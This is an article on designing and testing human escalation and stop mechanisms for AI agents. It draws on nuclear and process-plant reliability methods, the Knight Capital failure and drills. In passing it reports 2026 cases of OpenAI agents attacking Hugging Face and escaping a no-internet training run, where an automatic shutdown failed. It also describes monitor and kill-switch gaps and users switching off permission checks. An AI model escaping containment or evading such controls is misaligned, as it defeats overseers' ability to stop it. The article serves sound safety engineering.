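1. Estimate the time available, allowing for differences such as how fast the fire grows and how soon the detectors respond.
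2. Estimate the time required, and have a crew demonstrate the action under conditions as close to the real ones as practicable.
3. Compare the two times.
4. Allow extra time for whatever the demonstration could not reproduce.

The extra time is needed because an emergency is usually harder than a demonstration. The crew may have to work in breathing masks, force a stiff valve or find the key to a locked door. The person they need may be at the far end of the plant when the fire starts. Some crews will also be slower than the one in the demonstration.

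A panel of experts that met in 2004 suggested that allowing twice the demonstrated time would reasonably cover these uncertainties. The NRC includes the panel's work as an example and warns that a factor of 2 is not always right. Under the HCR/ORE formula, if the demonstrated time is the median, people given twice that time miss the deadline in 1% of cases when σ is 0.3, but in 22% when it is 0.9. Doubling may suit trained crews performing a rehearsed action, because their times probably vary little, but it is a poor rule for engineers diagnosing unfamiliar faults.

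If the crew fails the demonstration, the plant can choose a shorter route, store the tools beside the valve or divide the work among more people, and try again. It can also recalculate the time available if the first estimate was unrealistically short. Otherwise it has to protect the equipment another way, for example with fire barriers and automatic sprinklers. Complex actions need repeated demonstrations, because somebody may later block the route or move the tools.

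*Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one plant's evaluation under this guidance, is 98 pages long and includes estimates of how fast smoke detectors respond, plans of the fire areas and photographs of the equipment that operators must handle. A software company could do a smaller evaluation by having an on-call engineer stop a test agent from home, at night, with her own phone and password.

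### How process plants credit an operator

Engineers at process plants need a single probability that the operator will fail because they combine several safeguards in one calculation, called layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often a dangerous event would start, then multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails. If a tank would overfill once in 10 years, an operator who fails 10% of the time reduces that to once in 100 years. Adding an automatic valve with the same failure rate reduces it to once in 1,000 years.

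The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, so the operator has to meet strict conditions. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, explain the rules that they use as process safety consultants. An IPL is an independent protection layer, a safeguard that can count in the calculation. Among their conditions are these:

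- An operator whose mistake caused the problem can't count as the safeguard against it. The fatigue or poor instructions behind the first mistake may still be there.
- If the plant's ordinary control system already counts as a safeguard, an alarm that sounds through the same system can't count as another.
- The operator should be able to finish in half of the process safety time or less. That allowance should itself be more than 5 minutes for work in the control room and more than 10 for work out in the plant.
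- The plant must have a written troubleshooting guide for the alarm, and must train every operator who might receive it, including holiday cover.
- The plant must test its operators in drills or show in another way that they respond correctly and in time, and it must audit the evidence.

The third condition implies a process safety time of more than 10 minutes for control-room work and more than 20 minutes for work in the plant. The database engineer would fail this condition because half of her 15-minute harm deadline is 7.5 minutes, and she took 10 minutes just to give the command.

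Bridges and colleagues normally allow 5 minutes for a decision in a simple process and 10 in a complex one, if the signal is unambiguous and the operator has a troubleshooting guide. They don't count an operator's response to a fault nobody has seen before as a safeguard. Under these rules, an AI agent that fails in an unfamiliar way would need a safeguard that doesn't depend on a person's diagnosis.

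A plant can accept the usual 10% failure rate on expert judgement alone if the operator has at least 15 minutes and clear instructions, can act without help, and can see whether the action worked. Otherwise it needs drill results or a more detailed calculation. In the consultants' own version, an error rate of 0.0008 is the starting point. Analysts multiply it by a factor for practice and by further factors for conditions such as fatigue:

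practice factor = (250 ÷ n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n ÷ 1,000)²

Here n is the number of times a year that an operator practises the response or uses it for real. When n is 1, the factor is about 27 and the failure rate is 2.2% under good conditions. If the available time is barely adequate, about two-thirds of what the task normally takes, the rate rises tenfold to 22%, and the operator's response gets no credit as a safeguard. Written procedures that are no more than 75% accurate multiply the failure rate by 20, and Bridges and colleagues call that level of accuracy normal for the industry. The multipliers come partly from an NRC method and partly from the consultants' internal data, so outsiders can't fully check them.

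Drills give more direct evidence. Three companies tested operators on 12 alarms in 98 drills. A supervisor or engineer handed an operator a card describing the alarm and timed the response. All 98 responses were correct and in time. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes.

The results are encouraging, but the card removed any chance of missing the alarm, and each response was tested only 5 to 12 times. An operator team that fails 10% of the time would pass five drills in a row 59% of the time. As with response times, it takes 29 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 90%. Bridges and colleagues argue that results from similar tasks can be pooled, which would make the 98 successes strong evidence. That is reasonable if the operators and procedures are alike, but pooling could hide one badly written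 procedure among eleven good ones.

*Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) describes some companies that give operators no credit for responding to alarms and others that assume as few as one failure in 100. Bridges and colleagues assume no fewer than one in 10. An assessment tool in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* uses the times for noticing, deciding and acting to test whether one in 10 is justified, but does not cover claims of one in 100. One in 10 is easier to defend, because proving a 1% failure rate would take 299 successful drills in a row.

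### Wrong diagnoses

The main criticism of HCR/ORE, made in the NRC's review, is that the method essentially assumes "diagnosis will not fail given enough time". At Three Mile Island, the operators had more than two hours to find the open valve, but they believed it was closed. A formula based on response times alone would have given them an excellent chance of success.

The error grows as the window gets longer. For the team with a 4-minute median and a σ of 0.9, the formula predicts that only one response in 13,000 would take more than two hours. No company has enough records to check that figure, and over two hours, someone is more likely to confidently do the wrong thing than to respond too late. The Electric Power Research Institute itself warns that extending the curve to long windows can be "extremely optimistic". The NRC's reviewers add that the data behind the curve are proprietary,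 so others can't check how well it fits.

The institute's answer is to pair the formula with a second method, which uses decision trees to estimate failures by cause. There are eight causes:

- The information is missing.
- The operator overlooks it.
- The operator misreads it, or a colleague passes it on wrongly.
- The information is misleading.
- The operator skips a step in the procedure.
- The operator misunderstands an instruction.
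- The operator makes an error over an "and", an "or" or a "not" in the instructions.
- The operator deliberately breaks the rule.

Under the NRC's fire guidance, analysts either add the results of the two methods or take the larger. They then add the chance of a slip in carrying out the action, such as turning the wrong switch. If a fire has damaged some of the instruments but left the minimum a crew needs, the trees give a 5% chance of failure for crews trained to work with partial information and 50% for crews without that training. If the crew has no signals at all, analysts treat failure as certain, however long the window is.

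Adding a 5% chance of a wrong diagnosis to the earlier example changes the value of extra time:

| Window | Too late | Wrong diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 11% | 5% | 16% |
| 32.5 minutes | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| 60 minutes | 0.1% | 5% | 5.1% |

No window would any longer let the company meet its 1% target. To meet it, the company would have to prevent wrong diagnoses, for example by separating measurements from guesses in the alert, or use a safeguard that works without a diagnosis.

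A fixed 5% may be too pessimistic for long windows, because people with more time can notice and correct their mistakes. Bridges and colleagues cite older nuclear estimates that a control-room operator has a 90% chance of diagnosing a problem correctly given 10 minutes, and a 99% chance given 40. But the NRC's review calls a general curve like this an oversimplification when analysts use it alone, because it leaves out why people get a diagnosis wrong. More time helps if new evidence arrives or a colleague questions the first explanation, but it does little if every display fits the same wrong diagnosis. A later NRC method, IDHEAS, diagrams the crew's task and also models uncertainty in timing.

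A company's own alert logs may also hide wrong diagnoses. If an engineer presses "Planned" after 3 minutes while real records are disappearing, the software closes the alert and logs a fast response. Somebody therefore has to compare closed alerts with what actually happened and count cases like this as failures.

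## What the system does while it waits, and who may stop it

The database agent keeps deleting records while the engineer sleeps, reads the alert or decides what to do. It could instead have asked before deleting anything, or stopped automatically when the monitor sent the alert. A company that doesn't choose among these options usually ends up with a system that carries on, because software keeps running until something stops it.

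### Four ways to wait

Designers have four basic arrangements, which differ most in what happens if nobody answers:

| Arrangement | If nobody answers | Example from the database company |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the action until a person approves it | It never happens | An agent asks for access to a table outside its task |
| Proceed unless a person vetoes it in time | It happens | The billing agent's invoices go out after 30 minutes |
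| Continue while a person investigates | The work goes on | The clean-up agent deletes records until somebody stops it |
| Stop first and ask afterwards | The work stays stopped | The system blocks an agent that is sending customer records to an outside address |

According to IT Brief New Zealand, when a monitor at OpenAI pauses an agent's session, the user reviews the case and decides whether the model should continue.

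In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, published a scale of ten levels of automation. Researchers usually give it in a shortened form like this:

| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | |
| 2 | Lists all the options | |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | |
| 4 | Recommends one | |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Hold until approved |
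| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Proceed unless vetoed |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | Continue while a person investigates |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked | |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it chooses to | |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | |

Stopping first has no row of its own because the scale rates one decision at a time, and an alert involves at least two, doing the work and stopping it. When the clean-up agent deletes records and the engineer has a "Stop" button, deleting is at level 7 but stopping is at level 5. If the system stops first, stopping is at level 7 and restarting is at level 5. If the system stops the agent at minute 14 unless the engineer has pressed "Planned", stopping is at level 6. A company that describes its agents as highly automated may therefore still depend on a person to stop them every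 time.

### Choosing an arrangement

Holding an action until someone approves it makes sense when the action is irreversible, rare, and able to wait. If requests come all day, people start approving them out of habit. Waiting can also do harm. If an agent needs permission to lock a stolen account, the thief keeps access until someone answers.

A veto suits frequent actions that are usually right and cause only modest harm when wrong. It saves people from approving every invoice, but it treats silence as consent, and a person may be silent because her phone battery is dead. An irreversible action should not go ahead just because nobody has objected.

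Whether the system should continue or stop while it waits depends on how fast the harm grows and how disruptive a false stop would be. We can roughly compare the two options using the database figures from earlier sections. About 8% of alerts are real, a loss of records takes up 500 hours of work, a false stop takes up one hour, and engineers miss 11% of their deadlines. An automatic stop works 99% of the time, and an engineer also receives every alert and may catch a stop that fails.

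| Arrangement | Average cost per alert from lost records | Average cost per alert from false stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue until the engineer decides | 264 minutes | None | 264 minutes |
| Stop first | 3 minutes | 55 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Continue, but stop at minute 14 if nobody has answered | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |

In the last row, the loss becomes permanent only when the backup runs, so the company loses nothing by giving the engineer most of her window first. The billing agent, however, sends 50 wrong invoices every minute, so the system should stop it as soon as the alert goes out.

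The result also changes if a false stop does more harm than losing about 43 hours of work. Both kinds of automatic stop would then be worse than leaving the decision to the engineer. A stop may do that much harm if it throws away days of computing or shuts a shop's checkout. In that case, the company could use a smaller intervention, such as taking away the agent's permission to delete while letting the rest of its work go on.

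### Default actions and timeouts

A default action needs a timer, and the timer should start when the alert goes out. If it started only when someone acknowledged the alert, a person who slept through the alert would delay the action indefinitely.

Acknowledging an alert shouldn't cancel the timer either. Paging software commonly stops calling other people once somebody acknowledges, which avoids waking the whole team. But if the engineer then misreads the situation or falls asleep again, nobody else will hear about it. The system therefore needs a second timer that only a decision can end, such as pressing "Stop run 8841" or "Planned". The engineer could ask for more time, but the system shouldn't let her extend the timer past the harm deadline.

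If the automatic stop at minute 14 fails, no time remains to try anything else. Moving the timeout to minute 11 would leave three more minutes to notice the failure and revoke the agent's password, but it would also stop more harmless jobs. Under the earlier formula, 18% of alerts are still open 9 minutes after they go out, compared with 11% after 12 minutes. With 100 false alerts a day, the system would stop about 18 harmless jobs instead of 11.

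The alert should state the system's default action, for example, "If nobody answers by 03:11, run 8841 will stop." An engineer who knows this can use the remaining minutes to investigate. She may also be tempted to go back to sleep, which is harmless only if the stop works.

### Whom to page, and when

If the first person doesn't answer, the paging software calls someone else. Calling that person sooner leaves them more time but disturbs them more often. For the team with a 4-minute median, a σ of 0.9 and a 12-minute window:

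| Second engineer paged | Share of alerts that disturb the second engineer | Deadlines missed |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 100% | 1.2% |
| After 3 minutes | 63% | 2.0% |
| After 5 minutes | 40% | 3.0% |
| After 9 minutes | 18% | 6.9% |
| Never | None | 11% |

As before, the real miss rates will be higher if the two engineers' delays are linked. The figures also depend on the first engineer continuing to work on the case after the second joins.

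If the deadline is 12 minutes after the alert and the software calls three people at 5-minute intervals, the third person gets the call with only 2 minutes left and would miss the deadline 78% of the time. It makes little sense to call a manager third just because only the manager may approve a stop. The first two people should be able to diagnose the fault and stop the agent, and the manager can hear about it afterwards.

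### The right to stop

An engineer with stop authority can halt the system without first phoning for permission. The authority is useful only if whoever answers the alert has it, including the newest person on the rota, and if the company supports the decision even when the stop turns out to be unnecessary. If an engineer has to justify a lost hour to an angry project leader, her colleagues will learn to wait for more evidence before they stop the system.

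The right to restart can be more restricted than the right to stop. An unnecessary stop of the clean-up job wastes an hour, while a mistaken restart can waste 500 hours, so it is reasonable to let one person stop the job and require two to restart it.

Toyota's assembly lines combine workers' authority to stop the line with a timeout. A worker who notices a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader, and doesn't have to prove that the defect is serious. If the leader hasn't settled the problem by the time the car reaches the end of the work area, the line stops automatically.

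People with the right to stop a system still need to know when to use it. A rule for doubtful cases helps, such as the rewritten database alert's instruction to stop the run if unsure. OpenAI adopted a similar rule in August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule relies on people to notice when the 30 minutes are up.

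### OpenAI, 20 September 2026

A month later, an agent in an OpenAI training run that was supposed to have no internet access got a reply from a public chatbot. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber gives the same times to the minute:

| Time | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50:23 | The agent receives an unexpected reply from outside | – |
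| 10:02:11 | The monitor sends an alert with the highest priority | 11 minutes 48 seconds |
| 10:05:06 | A human reviewer acknowledges the alert | 2 minutes 55 seconds |
| 12:34:30 | Staff stop the run by hand | 2 hours 29 minutes 24 seconds |

The run lasted 2 hours and 44 minutes after the first reply, and 91% of that time came after the acknowledgement. Instant detection and acknowledgement would together have saved about 15 minutes. A company that tracked only time to acknowledge would have recorded this as a success, because the acknowledgement took under 3 minutes.

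TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) confirms the sequence in rounded figures and reports that an automatic shutdown should have ended the run but didn't. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* also describes an automatic switch that failed to act. The reviewers were reportedly unsure whether the run should be stopped, but neither article mentions this.

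The two causes may have reinforced each other. A reviewer who expects the system to stop a dangerous run has less reason to decide for herself, and if the run continues, she may assume it isn't dangerous enough to stop. The staff expected an automatic stop (level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), but the run continued until a person ended it. The alert could have corrected that expectation with one line about the current state: "Automatic stop has not run. A person must stop this job."

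OpenAI's 30-minute rule should also have ended the run sooner. The rule applies to training that involves tools, for models above a certain capability, and it appears to cover this run. Counting from the alert, the teams had until 10:32 to show that the alert was false or pause the run, but they stopped it two hours after that deadline. A timer linked to the stop command would have enforced the rule even if everyone involved remained unsure.

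According to NDTV Profit, the agent sent the chatbot 18 more requests after its first test question, so the delay seems to have done little harm this time. OpenAI still treated the incident as serious and suspended the training of its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

NDTV Profit quotes OpenAI as explaining that its safety case had assumed "monitoring would detect attempts that succeeded". On 20 September, the monitor detected one in 12 minutes. Assuming detection is not enough for an escalation path, because the safety case must also establish that someone or something will act on the alert, and how soon.

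### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the two-and-a-half-hour gap led OpenAI to revise its procedures for intervening. The company has since announced several new triggers and rules on who may make decisions.

The clearest trigger is a model reaching the internet. Under the policy OpenAI published on 18 November, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects this, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The policy moves the stop decision, which took reviewers two and a half hours, from level 5 to level 7.

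The trigger still depends on the monitor correctly identifying what happened. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found earlier cases of agents reaching outside services, and that the monitor had not always given these cases the expected severity. If an agent didn't get the information it was looking for, some alerts classed its attempt to get out as a failure. A trigger that covers attempts as well as successes would avoid that mistake but would cause more stops.

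OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that handles the stops, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains how it works. Each research job registers and gets an identification number. When the job requests output from a model, the program running the model confirms that the job still has permission, either by checking with Control Room or by using a recent stored answer. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring system withdraws the permission, and the program then rejects the job's further requests. Because of the stored answers, a stop can take up to 35 seconds to reach every program.

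The 35 seconds cover only the stopping time, so if reviewers again took two and a half hours to decide, Control Room would cut off the model 35 seconds after they decided. The larger gain comes from letting the monitor give the command. If it had done so when it sent its alert at 10:02:11 on 20 September, the model's output would have ended by 10:02:46, about 12 minutes after the first outside reply.

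Taken together, OpenAI's announcements divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Start a research job in which a model acts as an agent | The job must have an approved safety case |
| Stop a job after a model reaches the internet | The system, automatically |
| Stop a job for another reason | A researcher or a monitoring system |
| Pause after an alert about a critical security boundary | The safety, security and research teams, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
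| Move a model from research to use inside the company, or from there to the public | A safety review |

The first row is an example of holding until approved. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. For the last row, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. That suits a decision that can take weeks, but a committee can't answer an alert and stop a run within half an hour.

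In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), people respond only after four automated layers, which range from probes of the model's internal activity to an automated investigation. A good investigation leaves less for the person who receives the alert to diagnose. That person may also be more inclined to accept its conclusion, as readers of other machine-written summaries are.

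### Knight Capital's 97 e-mails

The trading firm Knight Capital had no automatic stop when its software went wrong on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) detailed the incident in its October 2013 order against the firm.

Knight's software split customers' orders to buy or sell shares into smaller ones and sent these to the market. In the days before the accident, the firm installed new code on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which the new orders switched on by mistake. The function no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

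The first sign came at about 8:01 that morning, when an internal system began e-mailing a group of staff about an error it described as "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of these messages by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The wording might have misled anyone who did, since "disabled" suggests that a dangerous function is safely off. Nobody had to act on the messages, so no timer ran and there was no default action, and the trading system entered the market as usual.

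The faulty trading ran for about 45 minutes. While processing 212 customer orders, the software made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Staff tried to find the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began running the old function too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff during a serious incident.

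Continuing to trade during the investigation was a bad choice here because every extra minute cost so much. People under that pressure can also make the fault worse when they work on a live system they don't yet understand. If the staff had stopped the trading first, the same mistake with the seven servers would have cost nothing.

An automatic limit on Knight's holdings might have stopped the trading sooner than any person could. Knight collected the unexplained trades in an account with a $2 million limit, but hadn't connected that limit to automatic controls. By the end, it had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in the first second.

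### When an automatic stop fails

Automatic stopping removes the longest and least predictable delay in both cases. But an automatic stop that doesn't work can be worse than none, because people come to rely on it. Suppose that engineers miss 11% of deadlines when they know the stop depends on them, but 60% when they expect the system to handle it. If the automatic stop works 99% of the time, only 0.6% of deadlines pass with the agent still running. If it has failed completely without anyone noticing, 60% of deadlines pass that way. With these invented figures, the automatic stop is better than relying on engineers alone if it works more than about 82% of the time.

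The person on call needs to know whether the automatic stop worked. An unconfirmed stop command is no better here than the unconfirmed stops in OpenAI's alerts to developers. If no effect appears in the log within a minute, the system should send a new alert that the automatic stop has failed.

OpenAI's Control Room deals with one kind of silent failure by blocking everything. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that if Control Room itself breaks down, models refuse all requests until it recovers. OpenAI already applies this rule to its most advanced research and planned to extend it to the rest within days. One fault can therefore halt every experiment at once. The rule is sensible in a research cluster, where a halt mainly wastes time and computing, but it would be a poor choice for software that runs a hospital's ventilators.

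Some systems cannot safely stop abruptly. A self-driving car whose driver doesn't respond performs a minimum risk manoeuvre instead of cutting its engine in the fast lane. If an agent takes a website offline to update it and is halted halfway, the site stays offline. Even at Knight, a stop at 9:45 would have left the firm with a huge number of unwanted shares to sell, although that would have cost far less than another half-hour of trading.

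Designers can let the agent finish its current step before it stops, but stopping then takes longer. If the database agent needed 4 minutes to reach a safe point instead of 1, the engineer's window would shrink from 12 minutes to 9, and she would miss 18% of her deadlines instead of 11%.

CIOL notes that under Control Room, a research job may keep running after it loses permission, although it can't get any more output from the model. If the model has already written and started a program that deletes files, cutting off the model may not stop the deletions, so the company has to stop that program as well.

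People who lose an hour's work to each false stop will ask for exemptions from the monitor, raise its threshold or find a way round it, just as many of Claude Code's users switched off its permission checks.

The Insider reports that OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside Control Room, which should catch researchers who bypass it. That check won't reveal whether managers have made the triggers less sensitive because stops were delaying research. According to CIOL, OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used Control Room to end a job or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

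## Testing the escalation path

On 20 September, OpenAI discovered during a real incident that its automatic shutdown didn't work. A company can look for such faults beforehand by testing whether people understand the alert and respond in time, and whether the stop command stops the machine. The pass marks suggested here suit the database company and are not industry standards.

### The comprehension test

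The people who write an alert know what it means, so they can't judge whether it is clear. The organiser should test it on five people from the on-call rota who know nothing about the case. Each receives the alert on their own phone, exactly as a real one would appear, and has a minute to read it. They then put the phone away and write down what is going wrong, the latest time they can act, and what they would do. The organiser should also include a low-priority alert that calls for a different action, so that nobody can pass by answering "stop it" every time.

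The alert passes if all five people get all three answers right. If the wording misleads one reader in three, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the five will make a mistake. If it misleads one in ten, the chance is only 41%, so the test will catch common misunderstandings but miss many rarer ones.

Wrong answers show which parts of the text to rewrite. Someone who gives the deadline as 03:15, for example, has confused the time the backup starts with the latest time to send the stop command. The company should then test the new text on five other people, because the first five already know the answers.

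### The unannounced drill

People taking a comprehension test are awake and know that it is a test. A drill should remove both advantages:

1. The organiser sets up a copy of the database with made-up customers and picks a time at random, including nights, weekends and changes of shift.
2. A test agent starts deleting the made-up records. The real monitor has to notice and send an alert that looks like any other.
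3. The organiser records when the engineer acknowledges the alert, what she does first and when she gives the deciding command.
4. If she doesn't answer, the drill continues until the second engineer or the automatic stop ends it.
5. The organiser tells her immediately afterwards that it was a drill, and they discuss what delayed her.

If a real alert arrives, the organiser ends the drill at once. A simpler drill sends only a fake alert, but it doesn't test detection, which can be the slowest step. Srikumar and Nguyen report that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

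The engineer passes if she gives the right command within 12 minutes. One pass is weak evidence that 95% of responses arrive in time. Showing that takes the 59 timely responses calculated earlier.

Even a few drills can reveal faults in equipment and organisation. *In situ simulated cardiac arrest exercises to detect system vulnerabilities* describes a hospital programme that ran 72 unannounced exercises between 2010 and 2013 to find such faults. Brigham Health's *Mock Code Program Goes Beyond CPR to Test Brigham’s Emergency Response Systems* lists what its drills are meant to check, including whether staff know the emergency number and whether the right people turn up. AORN's *Safety: Simulate Emergencies in Bedside Mock Drills* reports that staff at a new clinic in Pennsylvania took nearly a minute too long to press the emergency button because light reflecting off the silver wall plate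 hid it. The clinic put a red plate above the button before the first patients arrived.

Surprise drills can also do harm. In ASIS International's *How to Prepare for Drills* (2010), the sociologist Lee Clarke warns that a surprise active-shooter drill in a hospital could startle somebody into a mistake during an operation. Announced drills are safer and suit people who are practising something new, but they are a poor measure of response time because they guarantee that important staff are present, and a real fault may start when those people are away.

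### The end-to-end stop test

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on AI agents that lists interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles. They need separate tests too, because a quick engineer can't make up for a stop button that does nothing. In each of these tests, an agent is deleting made-up records when the testers intervene:

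| What the testers do | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Press "Stop" on an on-call engineer's phone | The database shows no deletions after 1 minute |
| Leave the alert unanswered | The automatic stop starts at minute 14, and deletions end by minute 15 |
| Run copies of the agent on every server, then stop them | Every copy stops deleting within 1 minute |
| Let the agent start a separate deletion program, then stop the agent | The separate program stops deleting too |
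| Block the stop command | A new alert reports the failure within 1 minute, and revoking the agent's password ends the deletions |

The confirmation has to come from the database, not from a screen that shows "stopped".

Confirming that the automatic stop works 99% of the time takes 299 successes in a row, as calculated earlier. That is far too many for drills with people, but a machine running one test an hour can finish in under two weeks. The tests should vary the load and the server, because 299 identical successes on a quiet system are little evidence that the stop works on a busy one.

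A copy of the system can also differ from the real one, as Knight Capital's eighth server differed from the other seven. So the company should occasionally stop the real clean-up job while it is behaving normally. Each of these tests takes about an hour of work, and the company should repeat them after any change to the agent, its permissions or its servers.

### Rare problems and inserted test cases

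People often miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), 12 people looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

Training doesn't remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in people who had just learned to inspect luggage. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers during ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common.

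*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't clearly change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average shift may be too high.

Most of these experiments put targets in 2–5% of the pictures, not far from the 8% of alerts that were real in the earlier example. The effect may be weaker for an engineer reading an alert, because the monitor has already pointed to the suspected problem and she doesn't have to search for it. If the effect does apply, she will dismiss some real deletions as "Planned".

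Many airports add test cases to the real work. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the picture of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns straight after responding that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, examined whether such tests also help people find real targets. In one experiment, 81 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. One of the two targets appeared in 80% of the inserted tests and the other in 20%:

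| Real targets found | Without inserted tests | With inserted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Target in 80% of the tests | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Target in 20% of the tests | 66.9% | 69.9% |

The second improvement is small enough to be due to chance, so a company that drills only for deletions may make its engineers better at spotting deletions but not data leaks.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted tests did not improve cancer detection compared with the simpler method of having two people check each scan.

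The two sets of results appear to disagree about feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people the right answer after every picture made them more reluctant to report a target, probably because it kept reminding them how rare targets were. Becker and colleagues recommend feedback, but they gave it only on the inserted tests, where nearly all of it reminded people that targets do occur. For alerts, this suggests telling engineers promptly about every drill they miss, and telling them less often that an alert was false.

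Tests also need to look real. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate how realistic 600 inserted images were. About a third looked unrealistic in some way, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners at that airport detected 88% of inserted images on average. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* reports that US airport security failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items in an internal government test in 2015. The countries and the tests were different, so the gap doesn't measure how much inserted images inflate detection rates. It is still a good reason not to rely on one kind of test, especially one that people may recognise.

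People also respond faster when they expect a test, as drivers did when they could anticipate a takeover request. The driving experiments don't show how much faster an on-call engineer responds when she knows a drill is due. The company can find out by asking her after each drill whether she expected it, then comparing response times for expected and unexpected drills.

### Measures to track

Suppose the company wants faster acknowledgements, so it lets engineers acknowledge an alert with one tap on a locked phone. These invented figures cover 100 night-time alerts about real problems or drills before the change, and 100 after it:

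| Measure | What it counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to acknowledge | Time to the first tap | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| 95th-percentile response time | Time to the deciding command, with unanswered alerts included | 16 minutes | Over 20 minutes |
| Unanswered alerts | No deciding command within 20 minutes | 3 | 8 |
| Wrong first actions | The first command stops the wrong job or dismisses a real problem | 5 | 6 |
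| Failed stops | The database doesn't confirm the halt within 1 minute | 1 | 1 |
| Missed deadlines | No correct command within 12 minutes | 11 | 17 |

Some engineers tapped the phone half asleep and went back to bed, and their tap cancelled the call that would have woken a colleague. A manager who looked only at the first row would miss this and think that escalation had become three times as fast.

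A rise from 3 unanswered alerts to 8 could be chance, so somebody should read the 8 cases. If most show a quick tap and then no activity, the new button is the likely cause. The company could keep the button but cancel the call to the second engineer only once someone has made a decision.

The other measures point to different repairs. Wrong first actions suggest that the alert is unclear, and failed stops are a fault in the machinery that staff training will not fix. Drills and real problems need separate totals, because a run of easy drills could hide poor responses to real faults.

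### Which agents need the most testing

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a September 2025 report from a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, helps decide where to begin. It defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent while it acts, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or escalates to a person. The need for it depends on three factors:

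- **Stakes:** how serious a failure could be. An agent that handles personal or financial data ranks high, and one that summarises documents ranks low.
- **Reversibility:** how easily someone can undo the action. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible.
- **Affordances:** what the agent's design lets it do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in more ways than one with a fixed routine.

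The database agent ranks high on the first two, even if it follows a fixed routine. The billing agent does too, since it sends invoices to customers.

The report recommends layers of checks before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single check catches everything. For the database agent, these could be a limit on deletions, the monitor, and a comparison of the night's total with a normal night's. Each layer needs its own test, with the others switched off in the test copy, because otherwise they may hide a fault in the layer being tested.

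Partnership on AI warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm operators or miss critical failures. It calls for more research, regulatory guidance and shared ways of evaluating these systems. Without shared tests, two companies can both claim that their monitoring passed even though they held it to very different standards.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Some companies will have a legal reason to keep test results. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

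- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
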